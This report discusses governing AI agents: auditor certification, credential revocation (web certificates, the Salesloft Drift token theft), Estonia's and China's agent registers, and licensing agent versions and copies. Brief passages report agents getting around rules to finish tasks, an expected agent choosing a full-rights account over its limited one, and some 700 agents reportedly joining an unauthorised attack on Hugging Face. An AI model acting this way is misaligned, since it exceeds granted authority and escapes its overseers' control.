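If several audit firms certified invoice agents, developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies. It often did no checks, and a 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Less trustworthy sites apparently had more reason to seek the certificate. Chan and colleagues suggest supervising certifiers and making them disclose how they work.

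Madhira would let each receiver choose which issuers to accept and whether it needs approval from one or several. If two industry standards define a term differently, the receiver can't mix their rules. Firm B's bank could, for example, accept approval from one audit firm for small payments and require it from two for large ones. The bank should also ask for the actual test results, since a pass from one firm may mean less than a narrow failure from another.

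Whoever runs the list of accepted issuers has power over the market. If large banks ran it, they might exclude a cheap but competent newcomer, and audit firms running their own list would have little reason to expel a member. An independent body with published criteria and a right of appeal would be fairer, but it would need funding.

Firm B can reduce its dependence on audit firms and on Firm A by running its own tests on the agent. Without giving the agent access to the bank account, it could have it process several hundred of Firm B's past invoices, with some fraudulent ones added, and compare its decisions with what staff would have done. This takes staff time and wouldn't catch rare errors, but it tests the exact version, settings and suppliers Firm B intends to use.

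## Withdrawing authority: web certificates and the Salesloft Drift theft

An issuer can cancel a credential in its own records within a second, but the cancellation has no effect until it reaches the services that accept the credential. This has been a problem for web browsers for years. Every secure website presents a certificate, a signed statement that ties the site's name to its public key. A thief who copies the matching private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires or browsers stop accepting it.

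### How a revocation reaches the browser

A company called a certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site, and can revoke it later if the owner asks. It then has to notify browsers of the revocation.

A certificate authority can publish a revocation list, a signed file with the serial number of every certificate it has revoked. The browser downloads the whole file to look up one number, and the authority typically issues a new file only every 24 to 72 hours, according to *zk-X509* (2026). Alternatively, the authority can run a live status service (OCSP), which the browser queries about one certificate at a time. The response is small and usually more recent, but the browser has to wait for it, and the authority learns which site somebody is visiting. A website can avoid both drawbacks by fetching the signed response itself and sending it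 with the certificate, which is called stapling.

When the status service doesn't answer, a strict browser would refuse to open the page. Its users would probably blame the browser, since the page would open in a laxer one. Most browser makers therefore chose to accept the certificate, a policy called soft-fail. But an attacker on the same wireless network as the user can block the status request, so the browser may accept a revoked certificate during an attack.

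Around 2016, engineers proposed a stricter form of stapling to close this gap. According to Helme, a security researcher, it never became popular because site owners didn't want their sites' availability to depend on a status server they didn't control.

### What Liu and colleagues measured in 2015

In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) found about five million valid certificates in 74 scans of the public internet made between October 2013 and March 2015. They then downloaded 2,800 revocation lists every day for six months. More than 8% of the unexpired certificates had been revoked, mostly because of Heartbleed, a software flaw discovered in 2014 that could expose private keys. Before Heartbleed the figure was just over 1%. Even then, earlier research had found that only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked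 their certificates because of the flaw did so within a month.

The team also built 244 test cases and ran them on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No browser made all the checks it should have, and no mobile browser made any. Chrome relied largely on a short list that Google compiled and sent out, which contained 0.35% of the 11.5 million revocations the team found. Part of the reason was the amount of data a browser would have had to download to check a certificate. The list for the median certificate was 51 kilobytes, and the largest list was 76 megabytes.

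Liu and colleagues describe the result as a chicken-and-egg problem. Site owners said they didn't need to revoke certificates because browsers rarely checked for revocation, and browser makers justified not checking by saying that owners rarely revoked. Banks and the firms that run agents could get stuck in the same way if each group waits for the other to invest first.

Those measurements are out of date, at least for Firefox. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, the desktop version of the browser now keeps a compressed record of all roughly four million current revocations on the user's computer and updates it every 12 hours. This takes about 300 kilobytes a day and reveals nothing about the user's browsing. By Mozilla's count, Chrome's list still covers about 1% of revocations.

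### The move to short lifetimes

Much of the industry has stopped relying on live checks. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, switched off its status service on 6 August 2025. The service had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason for the shutdown, since the service received each visitor's IP address along with the site they were visiting. Let's Encrypt still publishes revocation lists.

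The alternative is to let certificates expire sooner. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that a certificate describes the facts on the day it is issued and becomes less reliable as they change, for example when a domain gets a new owner. It also calls status services unreliable and the enforcement of expiry dates "incredibly reliable". That seems right, because the date is in the certificate and a browser needs only a clock to check it.

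Helme sets out the timetable:

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Hicks confirmed in *47-Day TLS Certificates* in November 2026 that the 200-day limit is in force. Nobody voted against the change, but five certificate authorities abstained. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* reports that one of them, TWCA of Taiwan, called the last step too drastic and warned that sites without automatic renewal might give up encryption.

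Let's Encrypt plans to reduce its own maximum certificate lifetime to 45 days by February 2028, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Since January 2026 it has also offered every site a certificate that lasts 160 hours, just over six days. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, explains that a stolen key can otherwise remain useful for up to 90 days, because the revocation never reaches many programs. Let's Encrypt has no plan to make the short certificates the default, since many site owners haven't fully automated renewal.

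### One supplier's tokens and 700 organisations

Drift is an AI chat agent that Salesloft supplies for company websites. Many customers used OAuth tokens to connect it to Salesforce, where they keep their sales and support records. Thieves stole those tokens from Salesloft and could then open the records of many companies without breaking into any of them. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Google's investigators found no flaw in Salesforce's platform.

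According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025. Google said the theft of customer data ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

On 20 August Salesloft announced that it had detected a security issue that day. In the same alert, it said it had "proactively revoked connections between Drift and Salesforce", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*. The Salesforce connections therefore seem to have ended within a day of the discovery, but 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last date Google gave. Cancelling them faster would have made little difference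 unless someone had noticed the theft sooner.

In the alert, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two programs, which would invalidate their old tokens. Krebs on Security noted that the alert didn't mention that thieves already had those tokens. Google's warning came six days later. Until then, a customer who had reconnected on 20 August had no particular reason to check what had been taken.

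The thieves also used Drift tokens to get into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August, according to the security company Wiz. Google cancelled the affected tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Workspace, while Salesforce and Salesloft cancelled Drift's tokens and removed Drift from Salesforce's app store. Wiz advised customers to replace every token and key for every program connected to Drift. No single company could cancel all of Drift's access, whereas one authority in California could stop Cruise's driverless cars because they all depended on its permits.

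Short-lived access tokens wouldn't have solved this, because the thieves also took refresh tokens, which can be used to get new access tokens. An accounting practice that runs the invoice agent for 40 clients would, like Salesloft, hold tokens for many customers. It should store each client's tokens separately and watch for unusual use, such as a token suddenly being used to download the client's whole supplier list.

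### Status lists and what they reveal

Issuers of verifiable credentials can use a compact revocation list. W3C's *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (2024) describes a format in which each credential has a fixed position in a long row of ones and zeros. In a revocation list, a one at position 52,318 means the issuer has revoked the credential at that position. A separate list can mark suspensions.

A list has at least 131,072 positions, which take up 16 kilobytes, or a few hundred bytes after compression if there are few revocations. The large minimum protects privacy because a bank downloads the whole list, so the issuer can't tell which credential the bank wanted to check. The protection is weaker for a small issuer. If Firm A has issued credentials to only three agents, a request for its list shows that someone is dealing with one of the three. Steele (2024) points out that privacy depends on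 who can watch the list being downloaded as well as on its size.

The IETF is close to publishing a similar standard that would also cover ordinary access tokens. *Token Status List (TSL)*, a draft by Looker, Bastian and Bormann, was with the editors for publication in November 2026.

The fixed position also creates a privacy problem. *ShadowPath* (Herbke, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who shows the same credential to a transport company and a hotel but reveals different facts to each. Both see the same position on the status list, so by comparing positions they can work out that they dealt with the same person. Two suppliers could do this with the invoice agent's audit certificate. A supplier that stopped doing business with Firm A long ago could also keep downloading the list to learn when the audit firm cancels the certificate.

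ShadowPath replaces the visible position with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. The holder downloads the issuer's data and proves that its own credential isn't among the revoked ones. On a desktop computer, the faster of two versions took a median of 372 milliseconds to make the proof and under 4 milliseconds to check it. The guarantee fails if the issuer and the receiver work together, and ShadowPath doesn't hide the holder's downloads.

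That delay is tolerable for an agent that makes 40 payments an hour. But the extra privacy adds little with Firm A's bank, which already knows whose agent it is dealing with. The privacy makes more sense for the audit certificate, which the agent shows to many companies.

### How many payments get through

The damage after a cancellation depends on how long the bank continues to accept the credential. If the bank never checks its status, it accepts the credential until it expires. If it does check, there are two delays. The issuer takes some time to publish the new status, and the bank may still be using a saved copy of the old list. So for a bank that checks:

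longest exposure = the shorter of (remaining life) and (publication delay + caching delay)

Suppose the invoice agent makes 40 payments an hour and, in the worst case, Firm A cancels a credential just after it was issued.

| Credential lasts | What the bank does | Longest exposure | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Never checks | 90 days | 86,400 |
| 90 days | Checks a list published daily and saved for 12 hours | 36 hours | 1,440 |
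| 24 hours | Never checks | 24 hours | 960 |
| 24 hours | Checks a list published hourly and saved for 15 minutes | 75 minutes | 50 |
| 10 minutes | Never checks | 10 minutes | About 7 |
| 10 minutes | Checks the hourly list | 10 minutes | About 7 |

If Firm A is equally likely to cancel at any point in the credential's life, the average exposure without checks is half the worst case, or 480 payments for the 24-hour credential. The last two rows are the same because the ten-minute credential expires before the hourly list can help. A short lifetime therefore limits exposure even without checks, but only if the issuer stops renewing the credential when Firm A cancels.

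The number of payments can be a misleading measure of the money at risk, though, because a thief who controlled the agent wouldn't keep to 40 ordinary payments an hour. Four payments of 5,000 euros would use up the agent's daily limit within a minute. Firm A therefore relies on the daily limit for protection on the first day, although the ten-minute credential would still help by preventing the thief from coming back the next day.

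The formula also counts only payments made after cancellation. In the Drift case, 12 days passed between the first known theft and the alert. At 40 payments an hour, a delay that long would allow 11,520 payments before anyone cancelled the credential, far more than the difference between 960 and seven. Firm A would probably gain more from comparing payments with purchase orders daily than from cutting the credential's life from an hour to ten minutes.

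### When the issuer's server fails

Agents must renew short-lived credentials often, so even honest agents soon lose access if the issuer's server goes down. Suppose agents renew halfway through a credential's life and the server fails at noon. An agent with a ten-minute credential loses access between 12:05 and 12:10, while one with a 24-hour credential can continue until at least midnight, by which time someone has probably fixed the server.

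The number of renewals is less of a worry. If 10,000 agents each renewed every five minutes, they would make about 33 requests a second. Let's Encrypt's status service handled more than 140,000 requests a second at its peak, with help from a donated content delivery network.

Long-lived credentials still depend on a server if the bank insists on checking their status. *Fine-grained CDN Delegation* (2025) considers website owners who let a delivery company serve their pages under a delegated certificate. An owner could run its own status service, and its list would be short because it has few delegations, but visitors' checks would fail whenever the service was down. A firm with three agents and one part-time IT manager may not be able to guarantee that such a service stays up.

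The bank also has to choose what to do when it can't find out whether authority has been withdrawn. Browser makers objected to refusing connections in that situation, partly because it would make status servers an attractive target, since knocking one out would take down every site that relied on it. Liu and colleagues replied that signed status answers can be copied and distributed like static files, and argued that browsers should refuse to connect when they can't get one.

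The case for refusing is stronger for payments than it was for web pages, because most invoices can wait an hour, but the bank may never recover money sent to a fraudster. The bank could still rely on a list that is a few hours old for small payments to established suppliers. Where a delay could hurt someone, as with a heart medicine renewal, longer-lived credentials and a backup issuer would be worth the added risk.

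### Who may cancel, and who can cancel by mistake

The party with the most to lose from a misused credential can't always revoke it. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) examines websites that move to a new hosting company, which is close to an agent's change of operator. It finds that site owners generally can't directly revoke a certificate their host obtained for them, because the host holds the private key and manages the certificate. An owner could prove control of the site to the certificate authority and ask it to revoke the certificate, but hosts rarely build this into their service. The old host may therefore have a working certificate for a site it no longer runs until the certificate expires.

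A client of an accounting practice could be in the same position after changing practices. The client should grant access from its own account at the bank, so that it can cancel the old practice's access without the practice's help. The audit firm needs the power to cancel its certificate, and the bank needs the power to refuse requests in an emergency, as Google and Salesforce did with Drift.

Delegation makes it less clear who has the right to cancel a permission. In Bucci and colleagues' example, Bob asked Alice to give Carol access to a file. If Bob later asks Alice to remove that access, Alice can rely only on her memory to decide whether he is entitled to ask. A system that records who requested each permission could check this automatically.

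Authority can also be cancelled wrongly. A manager might select the wrong agent from a list, or a former employee with a working login might cut off every agent the firm has. One certificate can cover several websites, so revoking it because of a problem with one can take down the others. Similarly, if an accounting practice used a single credential for 40 clients, revoking it over one client's dispute would cut off service to the other 39.

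It helps to make suspension easy and revocation harder. One employee could suspend the invoice agent immediately, while permanent revocation would need a second person to agree. A suspension could lapse if nobody confirmed it within a day, unless someone suspected a stolen key. The operator's contract should specify who pays the late fees if the suspension was a mistake.

Revoking many certificates at once is harder to manage. The web's rules require certificate authorities to revoke some faulty certificates within 24 hours, but the CA/Browser Forum admits that this doesn't consistently happen. In 2020 Let's Encrypt announced that it would revoke more than three million certificates because of a bug in its checks, but ended up revoking 1.7 million. An audit firm that found a mistake in its fraud test would face a similar decision about every invoice agent it had certified. If it cancelled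 all the certificates immediately, thousands of firms could lose agents that were mostly working properly. It could instead mark the agents for retesting by a fixed date and let banks lower their payment limits until then.

Whoever cancels an authorisation should give a reason. According to Mozilla, about half of web certificate revocations have no reason code, so nobody can reliably tell the dangerous cases from the routine ones. If Firm A cancels because of a handover to Firm B, the bank only has to stop accepting requests, but if someone stole a key, the bank should also check recent payments.

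### Invoices left half paid

Suppose that at 14:02 the agent asks the bank to pay a supplier 4,000 euros, and Firm A cancels the agent's permission a second later. The agent never receives a confirmation. The finance manager can't tell from the agent's records whether the payment went through, and if she pays the invoice by hand, the supplier may get the money twice.

Each payment should therefore have a unique reference from the start. If the manager resends the payment with the same reference, the bank can recognise it and refuse to pay twice. The bank's rules should also state whether a request it accepted before the cancellation still counts, and the bank should be able to give Firm A a list of everything the agent had in progress.

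Jobs that involve several companies are harder. The agent may have agreed on a supplier's portal to pay that day in return for a discount, then lost its access to the bank before it could pay. The bank has no record of the promise. Letting the agent finish its open invoices first works for a planned handover, but not if Firm A suspects a theft, because some of the invoices might be the thief's. In that case, a person has to go through the open work and decide what to finish.

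### The program keeps running

Cancelling the permission changes what the bank accepts but doesn't switch off the agent, which can still read invoices, send emails and retry the payment. The agent may also still have an employee's password, and Bucci and colleagues warn that agents have got around rules to complete a task.

Cancellation can't recover information either. Salesloft's customers got new tokens, but the thieves kept the data. Some affected companies believe the thieves wanted contact and support records to use in later attacks, according to McDermott Will & Schulte.

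Blocking one agent may not stop the behaviour, because a malicious user can start another that does the same thing under a new identifier. The bank would need to act against the person or company behind the agents.

When the invoice agent moves to Firm B, Firm A therefore has to shut down every copy it runs and delete the keys, as well as cancelling the grant. It should ask the bank to report any refused requests over the following weeks. If someone tries to use the old credential ten days after the handover, either Firm A has missed a copy or someone else has one.

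## National registers of agents in Estonia and China

A bank could use a national register to find out who is behind an agent it has blocked. Estonia plans a voluntary register of codes for people who use agents, and China has published guidance on identity codes for the agents themselves.

### From "ID codes" in June to an "agent code" in November

In June 2026, Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a proposal from his AI advisory council, Eesti.ai, to create official digital identities for agents. Agents would act for people, companies or organisations within clear limits, and others could verify and audit what they did, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*. ERR News reported in *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) that a user might limit an agent to viewing data,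 preparing a document, drawing up a payment or spending up to a fixed sum. The government wanted people to be able to use an AI assistant without giving it access to all their rights, services and data.

Michal called the new identity an "AI personal identification code". In Estonia a personal code belongs to a person, so some people concluded from the name that the state was about to declare agents persons. The attorney Peeter P. Mõtsküla wrote that agents "need collars, not passports", and the critics also included a constitutional lawyer at the University of Tartu.

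By September the government's project team had dropped the idea. Anni Lehari leads Aruait, a project at Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) that prepares public services to deal with agents. She said that agents wouldn't get personal codes and that the announcement had been a communications tactic, according to ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*. She didn't want to attach the personal code, which people trust, to a technology that nobody can predict two years ahead.

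The economy ministry then drafted a bill to let people register an "agent code". Other institutions had 12 days to comment, according to Äripäev's *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit* (2026). The ministry had first planned to let people and companies register agents, and to let one person register several. By October it had narrowed this to one agent per private individual, according to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*. The minister, Liina Vahtras, said the government would see how that worked before deciding what to do next.

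According to Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026), the cabinet approved the bill, which amends the Public Information Act, on 12 November. Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) reported the approval the same day. It said the bill aims to make clear whether a person or an agent has acted, and to link the agent's actions to a specific person.

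Even with cabinet approval, the amendment needs a vote in parliament, the Riigikogu, to become law. Vahtras wanted it in place by the end of the year, but little time was left. In late November the opposition was blocking committee work on the budget and a climate law, and after a recess week only two sitting weeks remained in the year, according to ERR News' *Opposition stalls 2027 budget and climate law debates*.

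### The personal code is an address

Estonia already has most of what it needs to limit what one person may do for another. According to *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), a personal essay on the plan, every resident has an eleven-digit personal code, and state registries, banks, pharmacies and schools all file their records under it. When two systems exchange data about someone, they use the code to identify that person.

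The code isn't secret, and Ilves describes it as an address rather than a lock. It appears on invoices and class lists, and a thief who learns it can't do anything with it. To log in or sign a document, a person needs an ID card or a phone-based equivalent (Mobile-ID or Smart-ID) and the right PIN.

People can also give each other mandates. A mandate is a record that links two codes and states who grants the authority, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends. For example, an accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, using rights the company has given her. Ilves counts at least 191 separate permissions he could give somebody for tax and customs reporting alone.

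This arrangement makes no provision for software. When the accountant files a return, the tax authority can tell that she isn't the company's owner, what the owner has allowed her to do and when her authority ends. When an agent files the same return with the owner's login, it impersonates the owner instead of acting as a delegate, and the tax authority sees only the owner. ERR News mentions an e-resident (a foreigner with access to Estonia's digital services) who has Anthropic's Claude deal with the tax authority and manage his bank accounts, while he occasionally enters a Smart-ID code.

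### Why the code would belong to the person

Ilves describes a design in which a person requests a second code for use by machines, rather than each agent having its own code. The second code would have the same format as a personal code but come from a visibly separate series, probably beginning with 9. Mandates would attach to this second code, and a separate register would link it to its owner.

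Ilves insists that each person needs one new machine identity that all their agents can use, however often they replace the software, rather than a separate identity for each agent. He cites Taavi Kotka's point that one person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on a given day. Registering each of them would be unworkable, and most entries would soon be out of date.

Suppose Mari, who lives in Tallinn, uses a bookkeeping company's agent to prepare her tax return. She gives her machine code a mandate, valid until 30 April, to view her income data and draft the return but not submit it. In February she switches to another company's agent. Her code and mandate stay the same, and she only has to connect the new software and disconnect the old.

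This is a different kind of portability from the one Firm B needs. The principal stays the same and the operator changes, as when a client moves from one accounting practice to another. Mari keeps her permissions when her agents change. An agent that left Mari to work for somebody else would take no permissions with it, which is right because the mandate covers Mari's data.

This convenience creates two problems, though. Mari chose those limits with the first company's agent in mind, but the second company's agent gets the same access even if it is much less reliable. And if the tax authority's log records only her machine code, the authority can't tell from it which company's software made a mistake. The authority could address both by asking Mari to confirm the mandate when she connects new software, and by recording the product and version with each request.

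Limiting each person to one agent does not fit this design well. If Mari also has an agent that buys plane tickets, she could register only one of the two. If she ran both through the same code, the ticket agent might be able to read her tax data. The limit keeps the first trial small, but it leaves out the common case of someone who uses different agents for different jobs.

It also leaves out Firm A and Firm B, since companies can't register to begin with. An accountant might use her own agent code for a client's taxes, but somebody would have to decide whether she may pass the client's mandate to software. The client agreed to let her see the accounts, but perhaps not her agent.

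### Cybernetica's objection: a code without a key

Cybernetica, a technology company that helped build Estonia's digital state, sent the ministry 11 pages of comments on the bill. The company called the bill deficient and contradictory, and thought adopting it unchanged would be dangerous.

The main technical objection to registering agents is that registration doesn't limit their authority. Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, raises it in an ERR interview, *Cybernetica arendusjuht*. A person can already connect an ID card reader to the computer where an agent runs and give the agent the PINs. The agent can then deal with every institution as if it were that person. Ansper points out that even AI companies have lost control of their own agents, so a way to limit an agent's authority would be valuable.

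Ansper's argument depends on how a service determines which account somebody is using. Suppose Mari has two accounts in the tax portal, one with all her rights and a read-only one for her agent. If her ID card opens both, the agent can log in with the card and pick the full account. Ansper expects that an agent would sooner or later abuse this choice. The limited account therefore needs its own means of authentication, which opens only that account.

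A person needs only one ID card or phone, but someone who runs a hundred agents with separate tasks and access would need the equivalent of a hundred ID cards, which quickly gets expensive. Ansper doesn't expect these to be physical cards, but he insists that they be as secure as the ID card, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID, because people would otherwise hand all their powers to something weaker and lower the security of the whole system.

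He also doubts that the state needs a central register. Engineers are developing protocols for the European digital identity wallet, which can hold verifiable credentials, and he thinks Estonia could adapt much of that work to agents. Some of these technologies don't require an agent to have a nationwide identity. In his view, any organisation could already solve the problem locally by giving its users limited accounts for their agents.

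The "Kratt Nation" paper, another Estonian proposal, also puts the controls with the receiving service, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*. A kratt is a creature from Estonian folklore that does its master's work. Similarly, Firm A's bank enforces the invoice agent's 5,000-euro limit.

But the local solution would be tedious for users. Lehari says that Estonia has 800 direct public services, and that few agencies run every step of a service themselves. Without a shared code, Mari would have to set up her agent's limits at each agency and cancel them at each one when she changed software. A shared code would let agencies recognise the same agent and might let her withdraw everything in one place. This is a good argument for a common identifier, but it is of little use until the agent can securely prove that the code is its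 own. Ansper therefore seems right about the order of the work.

### Liability, data protection and cost

The Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications (ITL) also opposed the October version. Its president, Ats Albre, thinks the government is moving in the right direction but that the bill doesn't settle who is responsible. If an entrepreneur asks an agent to send company data to Statistics Estonia, for example, Albre wants it to be certain that the entrepreneur is ultimately responsible and can't blame the agent.

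The government's team agrees with him about the aim. Lehari says the person is ultimately responsible even if an agent obtains something like a building permit on its own. She compares agents to companies, which can hold delegated authority while an accountant or board members remain answerable. But she says she isn't qualified to judge whether the law should treat agents the same way.

Making the user answerable to the state doesn't settle which company is responsible when the software is at fault. If a software company releases a faulty update and 5,000 people's agents file wrong tax returns, each person has to correct their return and may want compensation from the company. A register entry that links an agent to Mari doesn't help her establish which company was at fault. Britain's law on driverless cars makes a named company responsible for how the software drives, and Estonia could likewise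 require each register entry to include the software's supplier.

The Competition Authority and the Data Protection Inspectorate also criticised the bill. In *Kas loovutame oma isiku- ja tahtevabaduse algoritmidele?*, Kivipuur, a public administration specialist who opposes the plan, writes that the Competition Authority said nobody had assessed the economic risks and benefits of creating the codes and offering them to e-residents. Kivipuur adds that there is no data protection impact assessment either. This is a serious gap, because a central database that connects people with the software acting for them may show who uses an agent for health or debt services.

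Kivipuur also objects to spending officials' time on an experiment while the state has a large budget deficit. He thinks people who stop checking their own bank balances and phone bills will lose the ability to run their lives. Some may, but others already pay an accountant to handle such tasks, and the draft law wouldn't determine how many people use agents.

Only the Government Office, which also funds Aruait, approved the bill by the deadline. None of the ministries did, but that doesn't mean they rejected it. Äripäev described them as keeping quiet until the last moment, and the cabinet approved the bill a few weeks later. Vahtras had said she would revise it further, so some of the October criticism may not apply to the approved version.

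### "It creates no obligation for anyone"

Vahtras replied that registration is voluntary and that service providers don't have to do anything about the codes. If the technical working group finds secure authentication for agents too complicated or too expensive, the state can abandon the plan, and she says the cost will have been minimal.

She also defended writing the law first. In her experience, innovations often have to wait for legislation, so she wanted the law ready by the time the engineers had a solution. She said the technical group was already working in parallel with the lawyers, but conceded that nobody yet knew what the solution would be.

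Her argument works better for some parts of the bill than for others. A clause that lets an agency accept requests from an agent with limited rights would be useful whatever technology Estonia chose, but one that creates a central register already settles part of that choice. Ansper complains that the lawyers worked in isolation. He thinks they should propose a rule, let engineers explain what it would require, and then adjust it.

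Voluntary registration also has a practical weakness, because an agent that has someone's PINs can already do everything for them, and a code with narrower rights would seem like a step backwards. Careful people are the most likely to register, but even they may gain nothing if services are free to ignore the codes. The state could change that by making its own services accept the code and by offering something in return, such as a single page where people can see and cancel all their agents' permissions.

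The state can still abandon the plan, but doing so will become harder with time. Cancelling before launch would waste some drafting work. Once thousands of people have mandates attached to their codes, closing the register could stop their agents partway through a tax return. A trial with a fixed end date, like Utah's 12-month agreement with Doctronic, would have made the promise more convincing.

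Much of the technical work is part of Aruait (Reason Reserve in English), which has a budget of one million euros and runs until the end of 2028. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* lists Aruait's subjects as verifying agents' authority, defining responsibilities, making actions traceable and helping information systems work together. These cover most of the questions that the critics say the bill leaves open, so the law could be in force for some time before Estonia has good answers to them.

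### China's guidance gives codes to agents

China has approached the problem through technical standards. GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven documents on how agents connect with each other, includes an identity code for agents. The prefix GB/Z marks national guidance, so companies don't have to follow the standards. China had reportedly issued more than 2,000 codes by the end of July 2026.

That number doesn't show how many agents are running, since one code might cover a single copy or thousands. It also doesn't show that the agents work well.

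In the Estonian design, a code identifies a person, and the software behind it can change. If the code identifies the agent's software instead, the register must be updated whenever someone else starts running it. The last column of the table is an inference about how a register of agents could treat the invoice agent, and doesn't describe rules in the Chinese series.

| Question | Estonia's plan | A register built around agents |
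|---|---|---|
| Who holds the code? | One private individual, for an agent to use | The invoice agent, with Firm A listed as operator |
| What does it cover? | It shows that software is acting for that person. Mandates set what the software may do | It shows which agent is acting. Firm A's grant sets what the agent may do |
| How long does it last? | The code is meant to outlast any one piece of software. A mandate can have an end date | Until Firm A stops running the agent, unless the entry can move to Firm B |
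| Who renews it? | The person, by extending a mandate | The current operator, by confirming that the entry is still correct |
| Who can end it? | The person can withdraw a mandate | The operator or the registrar |
| Who can inspect its use? | The register shows who is behind the agent. Services need their own logs of what it did | The same, with a history of operators |

The Estonian arrangement is simpler for a private person who changes software, because the entry in the register doesn't have to change. A code for the agent is more useful when one company takes over another's agent. For example, Firm B's bank could look up the code and find that Firm A ran the agent until 14 March and Firm B from 15 March. The bank would then know to ask Firm A about a fraudulent invoice that the agent paid on 13 March.

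A register could hold codes for both firms and agents. The payment record would then include Firm B's code to identify the responsible party and the agent's code to identify the software involved, and the bank could block either.

### What a register can't do

Agents aren't tested before they are registered, so Mari can get a code for an agent that has never filled in a tax return correctly. The code shows only that the agent acts for her. The nurses' shared database is similar, but a licence listed there also shows that a nursing board has checked the nurse's training. A register of agents could also list certificates, but an audit firm or a regulator would first have to test the agents.

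A supplier that sees an official code might assume that the government has approved the agent. The register should state prominently that the government hasn't, as Utah did when it wrote that its waiver wasn't an endorsement of Doctronic's technology.

A register doesn't give an agent access to anything. An agent code wouldn't open a bank account, just as an Estonian personal code doesn't, and the bank would still need a mandate that covers the payment. Meelis Kull, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Tartu, supports the codes because they can help establish whom an agent is acting for, but he told ERR News that identity doesn't protect against mistakes. He wants people to be able to revoke an agent's authority and to know who is responsible when something goes wrong.

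A register also depends on agents presenting their codes. ERR News reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an unauthorised attack on the code repository Hugging Face in July 2026. The agent that set up their message board called itself PHASEONE10841. An agent that has left its permitted task has no reason to show a registered code, so services have to refuse or restrict software that can't show one. Private companies don't have to do this under a voluntary register, though each bank could make a registered code a condition of using its systems.

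The record of what an agent did also has to come from elsewhere. Estonia's data tracker, which lets people see which institutions have looked at their data, is a useful model. The cabinet has approved a separate amendment to the Public Information Act that would make the tracker compulsory and add about 300 databases to the 22 that use it now, according to ERR's *Valitsus liigub andmejälgija kohustuslikuks muutmisega edasi*. That amendment concerns lookups by officials, but a similar page for agents could show Mari that her software opened her tax records at 03:10 and tried to submit a return she had only asked it to draft.

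Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI provides guidance but does not create a register. This avoids the cost of a central database and the risk of outdated entries, but it leaves a bank there with no official list to check when an unfamiliar agent requests a payment. The bank has to rely on its contract with the customer, which can require the customer to name its agents and report any change of operator before the new operator starts.

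## How licensing software differs from licensing people

A nurse is one person, her skills change slowly, and she has a career to lose. None of this is true of the invoice agent, so its permit needs rules that professional licences have never had to include.

### A version, an instance or a number of copies

Unlike a nursing licence, which covers one person, an agent's licence has to specify how many copies it covers, because Firm A could start fifty more in an afternoon. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can ensure that only one copy of an agent is running without tying it to particular hardware, since anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run another copy.

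The licence could cover a version, meaning a particular model with particular instructions and tools, which suits the examiner, because that is what the examiner tests. But copies of the same version come to differ as they are used. Chan and colleagues define an instance partly by its history, tools and memory, and point out that two instances of one model can behave differently and so may deserve different treatment. For example, if Firm A's copy has stored a false note that a supplier has changed its bank details, it might pay the wrong account, while a fresh copy would pay the right one.

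Licensing each instance (running copy) of an agent would let the regulator stop that instance alone. But instances are hard to count, because the same hardware can process requests for several of them together. An inspector would have to rely on the operator's own list of instances.

A limit on the number of copies would cap the damage, although one fast copy can do the work of ten slow ones. A daily limit on the total value of payments by all of an operator's copies would be better. The regulator could combine this limit with a licence for the version, and require each copy to have its own identifier in the payment record so that the bank can block one without stopping the others.

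### When an update should void the licence

A board can renew a nurse's licence every couple of years because her abilities rarely change overnight. But a developer can replace an agent's model in a single night, and every copy may then treat a suspicious invoice differently.

California lists the changes that need approval, and *R-BED* proposes recording which components each piece of evidence depends on. Both help to sort updates. The licence also needs a default for changes that nobody foresaw. The default could be to lower the agent's payment limit until the examiner has looked at the change. The service would keep running, but the developer would be under pressure to report the change.

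If the developer rents its model from another company, and that company updates the model under the same name, Firm A may not know that its agent has changed. The licence should therefore name a dated version of the model and stop covering any copy that switches to another version.

Agents that learn from their work are harder to license. Misra (2024), in *Licensing AI Agents*, wants licensed agents to be re-certified periodically and also to improve continuously. These aims conflict because an agent that has learned from six months of invoices is not quite the same agent that was certified. The regulator could let the agent store facts, such as what a supplier usually charges for freight, but require a new test for any training that alters the model itself.

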